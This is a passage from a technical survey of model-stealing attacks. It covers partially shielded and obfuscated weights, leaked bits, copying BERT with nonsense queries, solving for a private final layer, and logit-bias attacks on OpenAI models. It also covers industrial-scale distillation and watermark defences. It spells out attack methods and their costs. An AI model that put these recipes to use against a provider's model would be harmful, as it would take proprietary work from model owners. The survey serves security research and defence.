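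Comparing two attackers with the same public model and the same queries is a sound way to measure what the exposed weights add, but the fourfold advantage is partly due to a weak baseline. The attacker without the weights reached only 19.88% on CIFAR-10, far below the semi-supervised copy that Jagielski and colleagues made from 250 answers. The advantage would be much smaller compared with an attacker who also had many unlabelled images. The exposed weights would still matter to an attacker who has few images of any kind.

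### Exposed weights and membership inference

The device returns only labels, so Zhang and colleagues' attacker runs membership inference on the copy. The copy contains the exposed weights, which retain traces of the private images used to train them. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, membership inference was 81.10% accurate when the hardware protected only the last layer, compared with 82.75% when it protected nothing.

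The 50% baseline for a fully protected model is chance level. Zhang and colleagues expect this because the public model contains no information about the private training set. LoMime's copies picked up membership information from labels alone, but building them took far more queries than this attacker could make.

Model copying was much harder to stop than membership inference. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the computation had to run in protected hardware before each attack did no better than it would against a fully protected model. Depending on the design, the average was 82% to 95% for copying and 17% to 68% for membership inference. The lowest figure came from protecting layers starting at the output end. This suggests that the traces of individual training images were easiest to exploit through the last few layers, while the information needed to copy the model was spread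 through the whole network.

An owner can't choose a safe setting from these averages. For AlexNet, an older image network, protecting the last 39% of the computation was enough on two datasets, but the other two required 100%. An owner would have to run the attacks on each new model to find out how much to protect.

In Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, the owner leaves a public model unchanged and trains small additional pieces on the private data, rather than training a model first and then deciding what to hide. The protected hardware runs those pieces, so the exposed part contains only weights that were already public. Copies reached 1.23 times the baseline accuracy on average, and membership inference did no better than chance.

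With TEESlice, only about 5% of the computation had to run in protected hardware, and models ran at least six times as fast as they did entirely inside it. Zhang and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy overall, though ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.94% to 76.79%. TEESlice has to be applied during training, so it can't protect a model already trained in the usual way.

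### Disguised weights in language models

Designers have applied the same idea to language models, usually by disguising the weights they expose. The protected hardware gives the graphics processor an altered matrix, the processor does the heavy multiplication, and the protected hardware corrects the result. For a weight matrix $W$, an input $X$ and a secret mask $R$, the correction is

$$X(W+R)-XR=XW .$$

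A completely random $R$ would hide $W$ well, but computing $XR$ would then take as much work as computing $XW$, so there would be no reason to use the graphics processor. A practical disguise has to be simple enough to undo with little computation, and this simplicity leaves patterns that an attacker can use.

Suppose the disguise shuffles a matrix's columns and multiplies each by a secret number. The column (3, 4) might become (6, 8), which has the same direction. If the public model has the columns (3.1, 3.9) and (4, −3), the attacker can match (6, 8) to the first, because it is almost parallel to that column and perpendicular to the other. The public model therefore helps the attacker remove the disguise as well as fill in missing weights.

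This has led to a series of attacks and defences. The ArrowMatch attack matched columns by direction, so the ArrowCloak defence added a shared mask that rotates the columns. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) then broke ArrowCloak by exploiting the mask's simple structure. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) found a related weakness in systems that reuse secret noise to save time.

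Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that many published disguises combine the same four operations: shuffling columns, rescaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a mask with a simple structure. Even all four together leave enough of the column directions for an attacker to recover.

They tested their attack on four text or image classifiers with 86 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker had the disguised weights, the public base model, and labelled data equal in size to at most 1% of the training set. Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, the copies were about 90% accurate against every disguise. Fine-tuning the public model on the same data gave 62.5% accuracy, and using the undisguised weights gave 91.1%. These figures come from single runs, but the gap between the copies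 and the fine-tuned public model is large.

Without this processing, using the disguised weights was worse than not using them at all. Copies that started from the unprocessed weights were about 40% accurate, so testing the disguises this way would have made them look secure. Changing the secret keys regularly helped the attacker, because each change gave them another altered version of the same weights to compare.

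Zhou and colleagues proposed a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns. It reduced the copies' average accuracy to 62.2%, about what the attacker could get without the exposed weights. They tested it only against their existing attack, which relies on the patterns that the new disguise removes. They don't claim it would resist an attack designed to defeat it.

### Leaked bits

A leak may also reveal part of each weight instead of whole layers. Suppose a model stores each weight in eight bits, as a whole number from −128 to 127. The first bit gives the sign, so knowing that bit halves the range of possible values. Each further bit halves the range again. A weight whose first three bits are 010 must be between 64 and 95.

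Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSteal*, used such ranges to guide the training of a copy. Their attacker knows the victim's architecture and has about 8% of its training data, but can't query it. The copy minimises

$$\text{training loss}+\lambda\sum_w\lvert w-m_w\rvert ,$$

where $m_w$ is the midpoint of the range for weight $w$ (79.5 in the example) and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training pushes a weight outside its range, the attacker moves it back. The attacker fixes weights whose bits are all known and trains those with no known bits freely. A final round of training drops the penalty and the limits.

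On CIFAR-10, the victim was a ResNet-18 with 93.16% accuracy. An attacker who knew only its architecture made a copy with 72.68% accuracy from 4,096 labelled images. Knowing the first bit (the sign) of about 90% of the weights, which is less than an eighth of all the bits, raised this to 88.65%. Using all the leaked bits, which fully determined more than half of the weights, gave 89.15%, so the signs provided nearly all the benefit for this network.

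Later bits mattered more for VGG-11. The copy of VGG-11 was 70.9% accurate without leaked bits, 79.84% with only the first bits and 84.67% with all of them. On CIFAR-100, leaked bits raised the accuracy of a copy of another network from 32.81% to 59.8%, compared with 69.7% for the victim.

An attacker with unlabelled images could do as well without the leak. Rakin and colleagues compared DeepSteal with the semi-supervised method that Jagielski and colleagues had used, on a Wide ResNet. The semi-supervised copy was 93.2% accurate and agreed with the victim on 93.9% of images, compared with 90.35% and 91.82% for DeepSteal's copy. The semi-supervised attacker needed the victim's answers and a large set of unlabelled images, whereas DeepSteal's attacker needed neither. Rakin and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but didn't test this.

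Leaked bits may be more useful for fooling the victim than for matching its accuracy. The ResNet-18 victim correctly classified 62.58% of adversarial images made with the architecture-only copy, but only 2.21% of those made with the copy that used leaked first bits. On a traffic-sign task, the architecture-only copy was already 98.67% accurate, so leaked bits could hardly improve its accuracy, but using them reduced the victim's accuracy on adversarial images from 68.28% to 43.5%. The comparison with semi-supervised training doesn't include the victim's accuracy on adversarial images made with that method, so it is unclear whether unlabelled images would help as much in fooling the victim.

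Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, studied a different leak, the power a chip uses while it runs a model. They simulated noise-free measurements and found that the number needed to recover the weights grew exponentially with the number of layers. An 8-layer network took 5,000 measurements and VGG-11 took 20,000, but 200,000 were not enough to recover every layer of a ResNet-18. The recovered weights contained errors, but the copies of the first two networks were as accurate as the originals, partly because rounding and ReLU units cancel many small errors.

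Recovering only the early layers was still useful. Qaiss and colleagues kept those layers, replaced the rest with untrained ones, and fine-tuned the network on labelled images. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer images they needed to come within 1.1 points of the victim's accuracy, and the better the copy's adversarial examples worked on the victim. Known layers also made up for a shortage of data in the split-learning results.

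Such an attacker would struggle to obtain even those layers from a real device. Qaiss and colleagues added a realistic amount of noise to 12 million simulated measurements and recovered 33.9% of the first-layer weights and 1.74% of the second-layer weights of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier.

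## Language models with a public base or exposed scores

Most people who use a commercial language model can only send text and receive text, sometimes with scores. Gradients, which saved many queries on image classifiers, are hard to get this way. Services rarely return them, and an attacker can't estimate them by making small changes to the input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The output has a gradient with respect to those numbers, but a user can't change them by small amounts because the service accepts only whole tokens.

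An attacker can still replace "cat" with "dog" and see how the scores change, but this compares two distant inputs and doesn't give the slope at either. The distance between inputs also makes it difficult to search for ones near the victim's decision boundary. Krishna and colleagues tried to adapt such searches to text using HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose which words to swap, with limited success. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons why the attacks that recover a ReLU network's weights don't work on commercial language models. These models contain attention layers and activation functions other than ReLU, they are orders of magnitude larger than any network those attacks have copied, and their services return scores with limited precision.

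Membership inference offers little help either. It performs close to chance on a language model's pretraining data, although MExMI gained about four points of fidelity with it on a news classifier. An attacker copying a text model gets more help from having the public model that the victim's owner started from, or from detailed scores returned by the service.

### Copying BERT with random words

Krishna and colleagues attacked copies of BERT-large, a public 24-layer model, that they had fine-tuned on four tasks. The attacker had none of the training data and made queries either by stringing together random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary or by taking real Wikipedia text. For tasks with two-part inputs, the attacker added a simple rule, such as making a "question" from random words in the passage, with a word like "what" at the start and a question mark at the end.

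The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for SQuAD, where it gives F1 scores. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap the correct one. The costs are estimates based on Google's prices at the time.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Victim | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a sentence positive or negative?) | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
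| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| BoolQ (answer yes or no from a passage) | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | Failed | 66.8 |
| BoolQ, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | Not reported | 72.7 |

The BoolQ result is weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. On the other tasks, the copies are good enough to be useful. With a tenth as many Wikipedia queries, they still scored 89.6% on SST-2 but only 68.0% on MNLI.

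Hiding the scores would barely have weakened this attack. When the victim returned only hard labels, the copies built from Wikipedia text were 91.3% accurate on SST-2 and 77.1% on MNLI, less than a percentage point below the copies trained on full probabilities.

The copies learned the task more than they learned the victim's particular behavior. They agreed with the victim on 94.9% of SST-2 inputs and 82.2% of MNLI inputs, only a few points above their accuracy. On new artificial queries of the same kind used to train the SQuAD copies, agreement fell to an F1 of 59.2 for Wikipedia text and 50.5 for random words.

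It is surprising that nonsense queries can be used to copy a model. Krishna and colleagues trained five victim models on SQuAD that differed only in their random seeds. The models gave nearly the same answers to real test questions (an average F1 of 90.4 between pairs), but agreed much less on random-word questions (41.2). Much of what an attacker learns from nonsense queries must therefore be specific to one training run. Queries on which all five models agreed made better training data, but the shared answers were not obvious to people. Three annotators who answered a sample of these queries exactly matched the models' answer only 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 77% for real questions.

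The attack probably succeeds mostly because of the public base. BERT has already learned English, so the copy only has to learn the task from the victim's answers. Krishna and colleagues tested this by training QANet, a question-answering network without BERT's pretraining, on the same answers. QANet reached an F1 of 79.5 with real SQuAD questions as queries, so it could learn the task. With artificial Wikipedia questions it reached only 58.9, compared with 86.1 for the BERT copy.

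### A matching base or a better one

Krishna and colleagues also tried different pairs of base models, which helps show whether an attacker needs the victim's own starting weights or just a good language model. BERT-base is a smaller, 12-layer version of BERT-large.

| Victim's base | Attacker's base | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 |
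| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 |

Starting from the same pretrained model as the victim seems to help. An attacker using BERT-base did better against a BERT-base victim than against a BERT-large one, even though the larger model is generally the better teacher. But against a BERT-base victim, an attacker did better with BERT-large than with BERT-base. Using XLNet-large, a stronger model from a different family, to copy a BERT-large victim raised the copy's SQuAD score from 86.1 to 89.2.

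For this attack, knowing the victim's base model therefore helps less than having a strong one, which anyone can download. The comparison covers only accuracy. A matching base could matter more to an attacker who wants to reproduce the victim's mistakes, but Krishna and colleagues don't report how often the copy and the victim agree when their bases differ.

### Solving for the private layer

A different attack depends entirely on having the right base model. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) considers a classifier with two parts. A public encoder such as BERT turns a text into an embedding, a list $y$ of $n$ numbers, and a single private layer turns the embedding into class scores. If the owner kept the encoder frozen and trained only the private layer, the attacker can run the public encoder on each query to compute the private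 layer's exact input.

Suppose that there are two classes, that embeddings have only two numbers, and that the private layer computes the log-odds

$$z=2y_1-y_2+0.5 .$$

The attacker sends three sentences whose embeddings happen to be (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3). The service returns probabilities of 0.818, 0.971 and 0.378 for the positive class, which are log-odds of 1.5, 3.5 and −0.5. If the unknown weights are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the constant is $b$, then

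$$a_1+a_2+b=1.5,\qquad 2a_1+a_2+b=3.5,\qquad a_1+3a_2+b=-0.5 .$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $a_1=2$. Subtracting it from the third gives $2a_2=-2$, so $a_2=-1$, and then $b=0.5$.

Tramèr and colleagues used the same algebra on logistic regression, but their attacker chose convenient inputs such as (0, 0) and (1, 0). An attacker who sends text can't choose the embedding, because that would require finding a sentence that produces it. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues showed that knowing the embeddings is enough. Randomly drawn embeddings are almost certain to be linearly independent, so $n+1$ of them determine the layer.

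With more than two classes, the service's log-probabilities contain an extra term that normalises them, but it is the same for every class and disappears on subtraction:

$$\ln p_i-\ln p_1=(a_i-a_1)\cdot y+(b_i-b_1).$$

Each answer gives one such equation for every class after the first, so $n+1$ answers are enough for any number of classes. The attacker learns only the differences between the classes' weights, but these differences determine every probability.

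With a frozen encoder, 769 queries produced a copy that agreed with the SST-2 victim on every test sentence. That is one more query than the 768 numbers in a BERT-base embedding. The MNLI victims needed twice as many queries as the embedding has numbers, or 1,536 for BERT-base, because rounding errors make the equations less stable in practice.

There is little reason to copy those victims, however, because freezing the encoder made them less accurate. The BERT-base classifiers were 75% accurate on SST-2 and 43% on MNLI, where guessing among three classes would get 33%. Fine-tuning the encoder raised accuracy to 91% and 83%, which is why owners do it. It also changes the embeddings, so the attacker's equations contain the wrong numbers. Agreement between the copy and the victim fell steadily as the owner raised the encoder's learning rate, which controls how far its weights move. At the highest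 rate tested, the copy agreed with the SST-2 victim on 83% of sentences after 1,821 queries, and with the MNLI victim on 44% after 3,456.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compare their 1,821 queries on SST-2 with the 67,349 that Krishna and colleagues used to reach agreement about ten points higher. Krishna and colleagues set that budget to match the size of the SST-2 training set, so it isn't a measure of how many queries ordinary training needs. In another experiment in the grey-box paper, a copy trained in the ordinary way on 1,536 Wikipedia queries agreed with a fine-tuned BERT-base model on 91.6% of SST-2 sentences. This was a different victim, but the two had similar accuracy. On fine-tuned models, solving equations therefore seems to save computation but not queries.

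### The hybrid attack

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also combined the two approaches. The attacker first trains a copy in the ordinary way, which moves the copy's encoder closer to the victim's. They then discard the copy's final layer and solve for a new one, using the copy's embeddings and the answers already collected. This second step needs no further queries.

The hybrid was tested on six model architectures and three tasks, using a tenth as many queries as the victim had training examples. The largest gains, for the compact model DistilBERT on MNLI, were 3 points in accuracy and 4 in agreement. Averaged over all 18 combinations, agreement rose by 0.7 points. With only twice as many queries as the embedding has dimensions, the hybrid was usually worse than ordinary training. For one news classifier, agreement dropped from 91.7% to 81.9%, probably because the copy's embeddings were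 still too inaccurate for the solving step.

The small gains at the larger budget come from how the hybrid fits the last layer, not from extra knowledge of the victim. Both attackers have the same public base and the same answers. Ordinary training penalises large weights, whereas the hybrid finds the weights that come closest to satisfying all the equations. A better training method might produce the same gains.

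Real sentences made better queries than nonsense for the equation-solving attack. Against a fine-tuned SST-2 model, a copy made with 1,536 real sentences agreed with the original on 81% of real test sentences, compared with 63% for a copy made with the same number of random strings. Real sentences would also be more likely to get past a service that screens for strange queries. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expect that rounding or perturbing the probabilities would work better than screening, but they didn't test it. Returning only labels would leave an attacker with no equations to solve, although they could still train a copy on the labels.

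The attack assumes that the attacker knows which public model the owner used, but the equations also offer a way to check. With 768-number embeddings, an attacker can almost always fit 769 answers exactly, even with embeddings from the wrong encoder. Only the right encoder would also predict the later answers, so an attacker with a few hundred extra answers could compare the likely candidates. Fine-tuning makes both the test and the attack less reliable, because no public encoder then fits exactly and the best fit is only a hint.

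### What a language model's scores reveal

A model that generates text also ends in a single large layer, and the shape of that layer makes its scores unusually revealing. The rest of the model summarises the text so far in a hidden state $h$, a list of $d$ numbers. The last layer, a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns the hidden state into a logit for every possible next token:

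$$\ell = Wh .$$

The vocabulary is much larger than $d$. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, $d$ is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the 32,000 logits contain only 4,096 independent numbers.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, and $W$ has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Its logits are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_1+h_2$, so the third is always the sum of the other two. If one prompt gives (1, 2, 3) and another gives (3, 1, 4), every other output is a linear combination of these two. For example, (4, 3, 7) is their sum. Someone who doesn't know the model can find its hidden dimension $d$ by collecting outputs until new ones are all linear combinations of earlier ones, then counting the linearly independent outputs.

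Services usually return probabilities rather than raw scores, but the attack works in almost the same way. As in DFME, the attacker can subtract the average from each list of log-probabilities, and the results still have at most $d$ independent directions. Rounding adds a little noise in every direction, so in practice researchers look for the point where the variation suddenly drops to the noise level. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models, their estimate was within one of the true hidden dimension for five of them. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, has 768 dimensions but turned out to use only 757.

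The same outputs also reveal the last layer itself, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. If $G$ is any invertible $d\times d$ matrix, then

$$Wh=(WG)(G^{-1}h),$$

so a model with last layer $WG$ and suitably altered hidden states gives identical scores. An attacker can recover $WG$ but can't tell which $G$ is involved. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' attacker didn't face this ambiguity, because the public encoder supplied the hidden states. The two attacks solve nearly the same equations, and the public base makes the difference between recovering usable weights and recovering a scrambled version of them.

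### Measuring OpenAI's models

No commercial service returned complete lists of scores. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, to steer the model towards or away from certain words. A large enough bias pushes any token into the top five. An attacker can then compare that token's log-probability with an unbiased token's and subtract the bias to find the difference between their original logits. By repeating this for every token in the vocabulary, the attacker can rebuild the whole list.

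Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. The last two costs in the right-hand column are estimates, because the researchers did not extract the corresponding layers.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 |
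| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 |

OpenAI confirmed that all the dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the recovered layers matched the real ones almost exactly after the researchers corrected for the unknown mixing. The typical error was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 between an open model's weights and random ones.

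Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish a figure for gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores, and the variation among them dropped after about 4,600 directions. Hidden dimensions are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the count, so they guessed a hidden dimension of 4,096. They then guessed that the model has about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of that width have around that many. They note that the total could be much higher if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

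This attack gives an attacker only a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the last layer holds 131 million weights, about 2% of the total. The method can't recover the layer before it, because it relies on the last step being purely linear. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences, and Finlayson and colleagues say that knowing the dimension would not help a competitor improve its own model. Neither paper tests whether the recovered layer makes a copy cheaper to train.

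The scores are more useful for identifying a model. Two models with different last layers produce scores in different $d$-dimensional spaces, so the space works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues could tell which saved version of a small open model produced a given list of scores, even among versions from neighbouring points in the same training run. Someone could use this to find out whether a company is selling an open model under another name, or has changed its model without telling customers. It could also reveal the public base of a victim's model, but only if the owner has not changed the last layer, as fine-tuning the whole model does. Changing the earlier layers or adding a hidden prompt leaves the signature intact.

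### What the providers changed

The researchers told the affected companies in December 2023. According to the web page that announced *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited customers' use of token biases and log-probabilities in the same request. Companies that had never offered token biases, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable to the attack.

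If users can't combine logit biases with log-probabilities, the attack needs more queries but still works. An attacker who can set biases but sees no log-probabilities can adjust a token's bias until it just becomes the model's first choice, then work out its logit from the bias needed. The best version of this method takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when both features can be combined. Carlini and colleagues also show that an interface would leak logits even if it returned only the top token's log-probability and allowed only one small, fixed bias. Lowering another token's logit makes the top token slightly more likely, and the attacker can estimate the other token's logit from the size of the change, though less precisely.

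Removing biases would work, since neither paper describes a way to recover full scores without them, but customers would lose a useful feature. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing biases with a list of banned words, which would keep some of the benefit. An owner could also mislead the attacker by adding columns to the last layer and feeding them random noise. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, look like a model with 1,024.

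Finlayson and colleagues found that once an attacker has mapped the space of possible scores, about $d$ of the logits determine the rest. For a model with $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000, this reduces the requests needed for a full list of logits from at least 20,000 to about 800, and attackers can share the map. Full lists are good training data for a copy because they show the probability the model assigned to every possible token. But collecting them is still inefficient, because 800 requests yield the scores for only one token, while a single ordinary request returns hundreds of tokens of text.

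### Copying at scale

The largest known efforts to copy language models have used the text those models generate. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, which for a language model means written answers, computer code and worked solutions. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models.

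AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. The researchers assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Like the BERT copies, Qwen had already learned a great deal before this training, so a few thousand good answers were worth collecting. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is that a team can keep the answer to an expensive query and train on it again.

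Other projects are much larger. The published counts come mainly from Anthropic, which attributes the traffic to particular companies.

| Attributed to | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |

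The first row is from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The second is from a letter to US lawmakers, as reported by Lawfare, and the third is from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their figures would probably count some exchanges twice.

Sixteen million queries is fewer than the 20 million that DFME used to copy a classifier of small photographs, but each of DFME's queries returned only ten numbers, whereas a language model's reply can contain pages of reasoning. The traffic was also spread across many accounts. The first campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account and the spring one about 1,150, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. At the summer peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, 3,500 accounts would have averaged over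 800 each that day, which is much easier to notice.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named in February. According to the advisory, the companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, through resellers that hide their customers' identities and through premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers. They sought particular abilities, such as reasoning, programming and tool use. None of the methods described in the advisory involves gradients or membership inference.

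The agencies conclude that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development and not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. Heavy use of American outputs shows that the companies found them valuable, but measuring their contribution would require training comparable models without them. Some of the dates also conflict. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both American models came out after that period, and R1 was released in early 2025. Later updates to V3 might explain the discrepancy.

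People who know the industry also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

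The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly degrade the answers they give to suspected distillers. Sharing helps because distillers spread their traffic thinly across accounts and providers. Degrading answers is harder to get right, because honest customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies' advisory also reports that distillers already check the quality of the replies they collect to detect such countermeasures.

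A provider can instead try to prove afterwards that someone copied its model. Krishna and colleagues tested a simple watermark on their BERT models. The service deliberately gives a wrong answer to one query in a thousand and records it. A copy trained on the MNLI answers repeated 52.8% of those wrong answers after three passes through the data and 87.2% after ten, compared with 2.8% for a copy trained without the watermark. The watermark hardly changed the copy's accuracy. The test works only if the owner can query the suspected copy, and an attacker can weaken the evidence by training the copy again on answers to different queries.

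## Comparing results reported for image and text models

Researchers measure attacks on image classifiers by accuracy, fidelity and number of queries, and attacks on language models by F1 score, cost in dollars and number of exchanges. To measure how much an extra signal, such as a gradient or a few known layers, helps an attacker, one has to compare these results for two attackers who differ only in whether they have the signal.

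### Measuring what a signal adds

Oksuz and colleagues define the added leakage from an explanation as

$$\Delta = M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q).$$

$M$ is any measure of success that rises as the attack improves, such as fidelity. Both terms use the same attack $A$, ordinary model output $o$, other attacker knowledge and data $K$, and query budget $Q$, but the second omits the explanation $e$. If $M$ is instead something the attacker wants to keep low, such as the number of queries, the order of subtraction is reversed. The definition also applies when $e$ stands for known layers or leaked bits.

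In the later version of the *MEGEX* experiments, for example, $M$ is the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and $Q$ is 20 million queries. The copy reached 91.61% with returned gradients and 81.13% without them, so $\Delta$ is 10.48 percentage points. At a fixed accuracy of 81.13%, the attacker needed 2.5 million queries with gradients and 20 million without, a difference of 17.5 million.

$\Delta$ can also be negative. It was −21.86 points when Li and colleagues' attacker used gradients from a split model that was still in training, so the attacker would have done better without them.

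An owner deciding whether to switch off explanations therefore needs to compare the best attack that uses them with the best attack that doesn't. This comparison can give a very different result from $\Delta$. DisGUIDE, a data-free attack that doesn't use returned gradients, made a more accurate CIFAR-10 copy than MEGEX, which does. Switching gradients off might therefore gain the owner nothing, even though $\Delta$ for MEGEX is over ten points.

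The formula fits membership scores less well because the attacker computes them from the model's ordinary outputs. The owner can't withhold the scores without also withholding those outputs, so $\Delta$ here measures the value of the attacker's technique.

### Fixed budgets and fixed fidelity

Some studies, such as *MExMI*, fix the query budget and report fidelity, while others, such as the one by Milli and colleagues, fix the copy's accuracy and report the number of queries. This choice can make the same experiment look much more or less impressive.

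An abstract could truthfully report any of several figures for the same comparison. Jagielski and colleagues, for instance, compared ordinary training with semi-supervised training on CIFAR-10. With 250 queries to the victim model, the semi-supervised copy's fidelity was 35 percentage points higher (88.79% against 53.61%). The gap was 17 points with 1,000 queries and less than seven with 4,000. Semi-supervised training needed less than a sixteenth as many queries to reach about 88% fidelity.

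Accuracy scores can't be converted into fidelity scores, or the reverse. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) lists 44 papers on copying image classifiers. Of these, 26 report only accuracy, six report only fidelity and 12 report both. Five of the 44 papers gave the attacker gradients or explanations, and none of those five reports both measures.

### What one query returns

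A hard label and an input gradient each count as one query. A hard label from a ten-class model carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while the input gradient of one CIFAR-10 output takes up about 98,000 bits at the usual 32-bit precision.

The amount of computation the server does varies just as widely. An exact SHAP explanation, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs, requires the model's output for every subset of the inputs. Ten inputs have about a thousand subsets and twenty have about a million, so practical versions approximate the explanation.

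In their review of 47 image attacks, Oliynyk and colleagues point out that researchers also confuse the query budget with the number of queries an attack needs. The budget is an external limit, such as a price or a service's rules. An attack may stop improving long before it reaches that limit, so an experiment with 20 million queries doesn't show that the attack needs 20 million.

The review suggests comparing the number of queries with the size of the victim's training set. MExMI used about a third of a query per CIFAR-10 training image, and MEGEX's largest run used 400. Most attacks in the review used between 0.01 and 1 query per training example, while data-free attacks with millions of queries used at least 100.

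Few owners would allow the larger numbers of queries. In a survey of deployed AI systems by Grosse and colleagues, which the review cites, the most common answer was that outsiders couldn't query the model at all. The second most common was unlimited access, and some systems allowed fewer than 100 queries.

### Different victims and weak baselines

A copy's fidelity depends partly on how accurate the victim model is. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues ran 180 versions of an attack on each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 91.76% to 97.14%. The copies reproduced the victims' correct labels much more reliably than their incorrect ones, so a strong attacker could reach higher fidelity against a more accurate victim.

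This casts doubt on a result in *Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025). Their attacker collected 5,000 hard labels and built the copy on ViT-L/16, a large public vision transformer. The copy agreed with the victim on 94.28% of CIFAR-10 test images when the victim was also built on ViT-L/16, but on only 73.20% when the victim was built on the smaller ResNet-18. Raj and Varma conclude that building classifiers on large public models makes them easier to steal.

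But the victim transformer was 97.61% accurate and the victim ResNet-18 only 80.74%. The owner had trained only the last layer of each, which suits a large transformer much better than a ResNet-18. When the owner trained the whole ResNet-18, its accuracy rose to 96.54% and its copy's to 92.17%. Two models that accurate must agree on at least 88.7% of images, so at least 15 points of the 21-point gap in agreement came from training only the ResNet-18's last layer.

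Weak baselines distort comparisons too. MEGEX's advantage over DFME shrinks from 10.48 points to 3.5 when using DFME's originally published accuracy. Later papers can also misdescribe a baseline. Oksuz and colleagues describe Milli and colleagues' experiment as comparing gradient queries with label queries, but the ordinary queries returned scores. Scores are harder to beat than labels, so this description makes the test sound easier for gradient queries than it was.

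Missing details make such problems hard to spot. Only 18 of the 47 papers in Oliynyk and colleagues' review report whether the copy started from pretrained weights, and only seven report whether the victim did. The starting point can matter a great deal. Against one ResNet-18 victim, a copy that Raj and Varma built on CLIP, a public model trained on captioned images, reached 77.12% agreement, while a copy built on ResNet-34 reached 64.53%.

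### Behaviour that the test set misses

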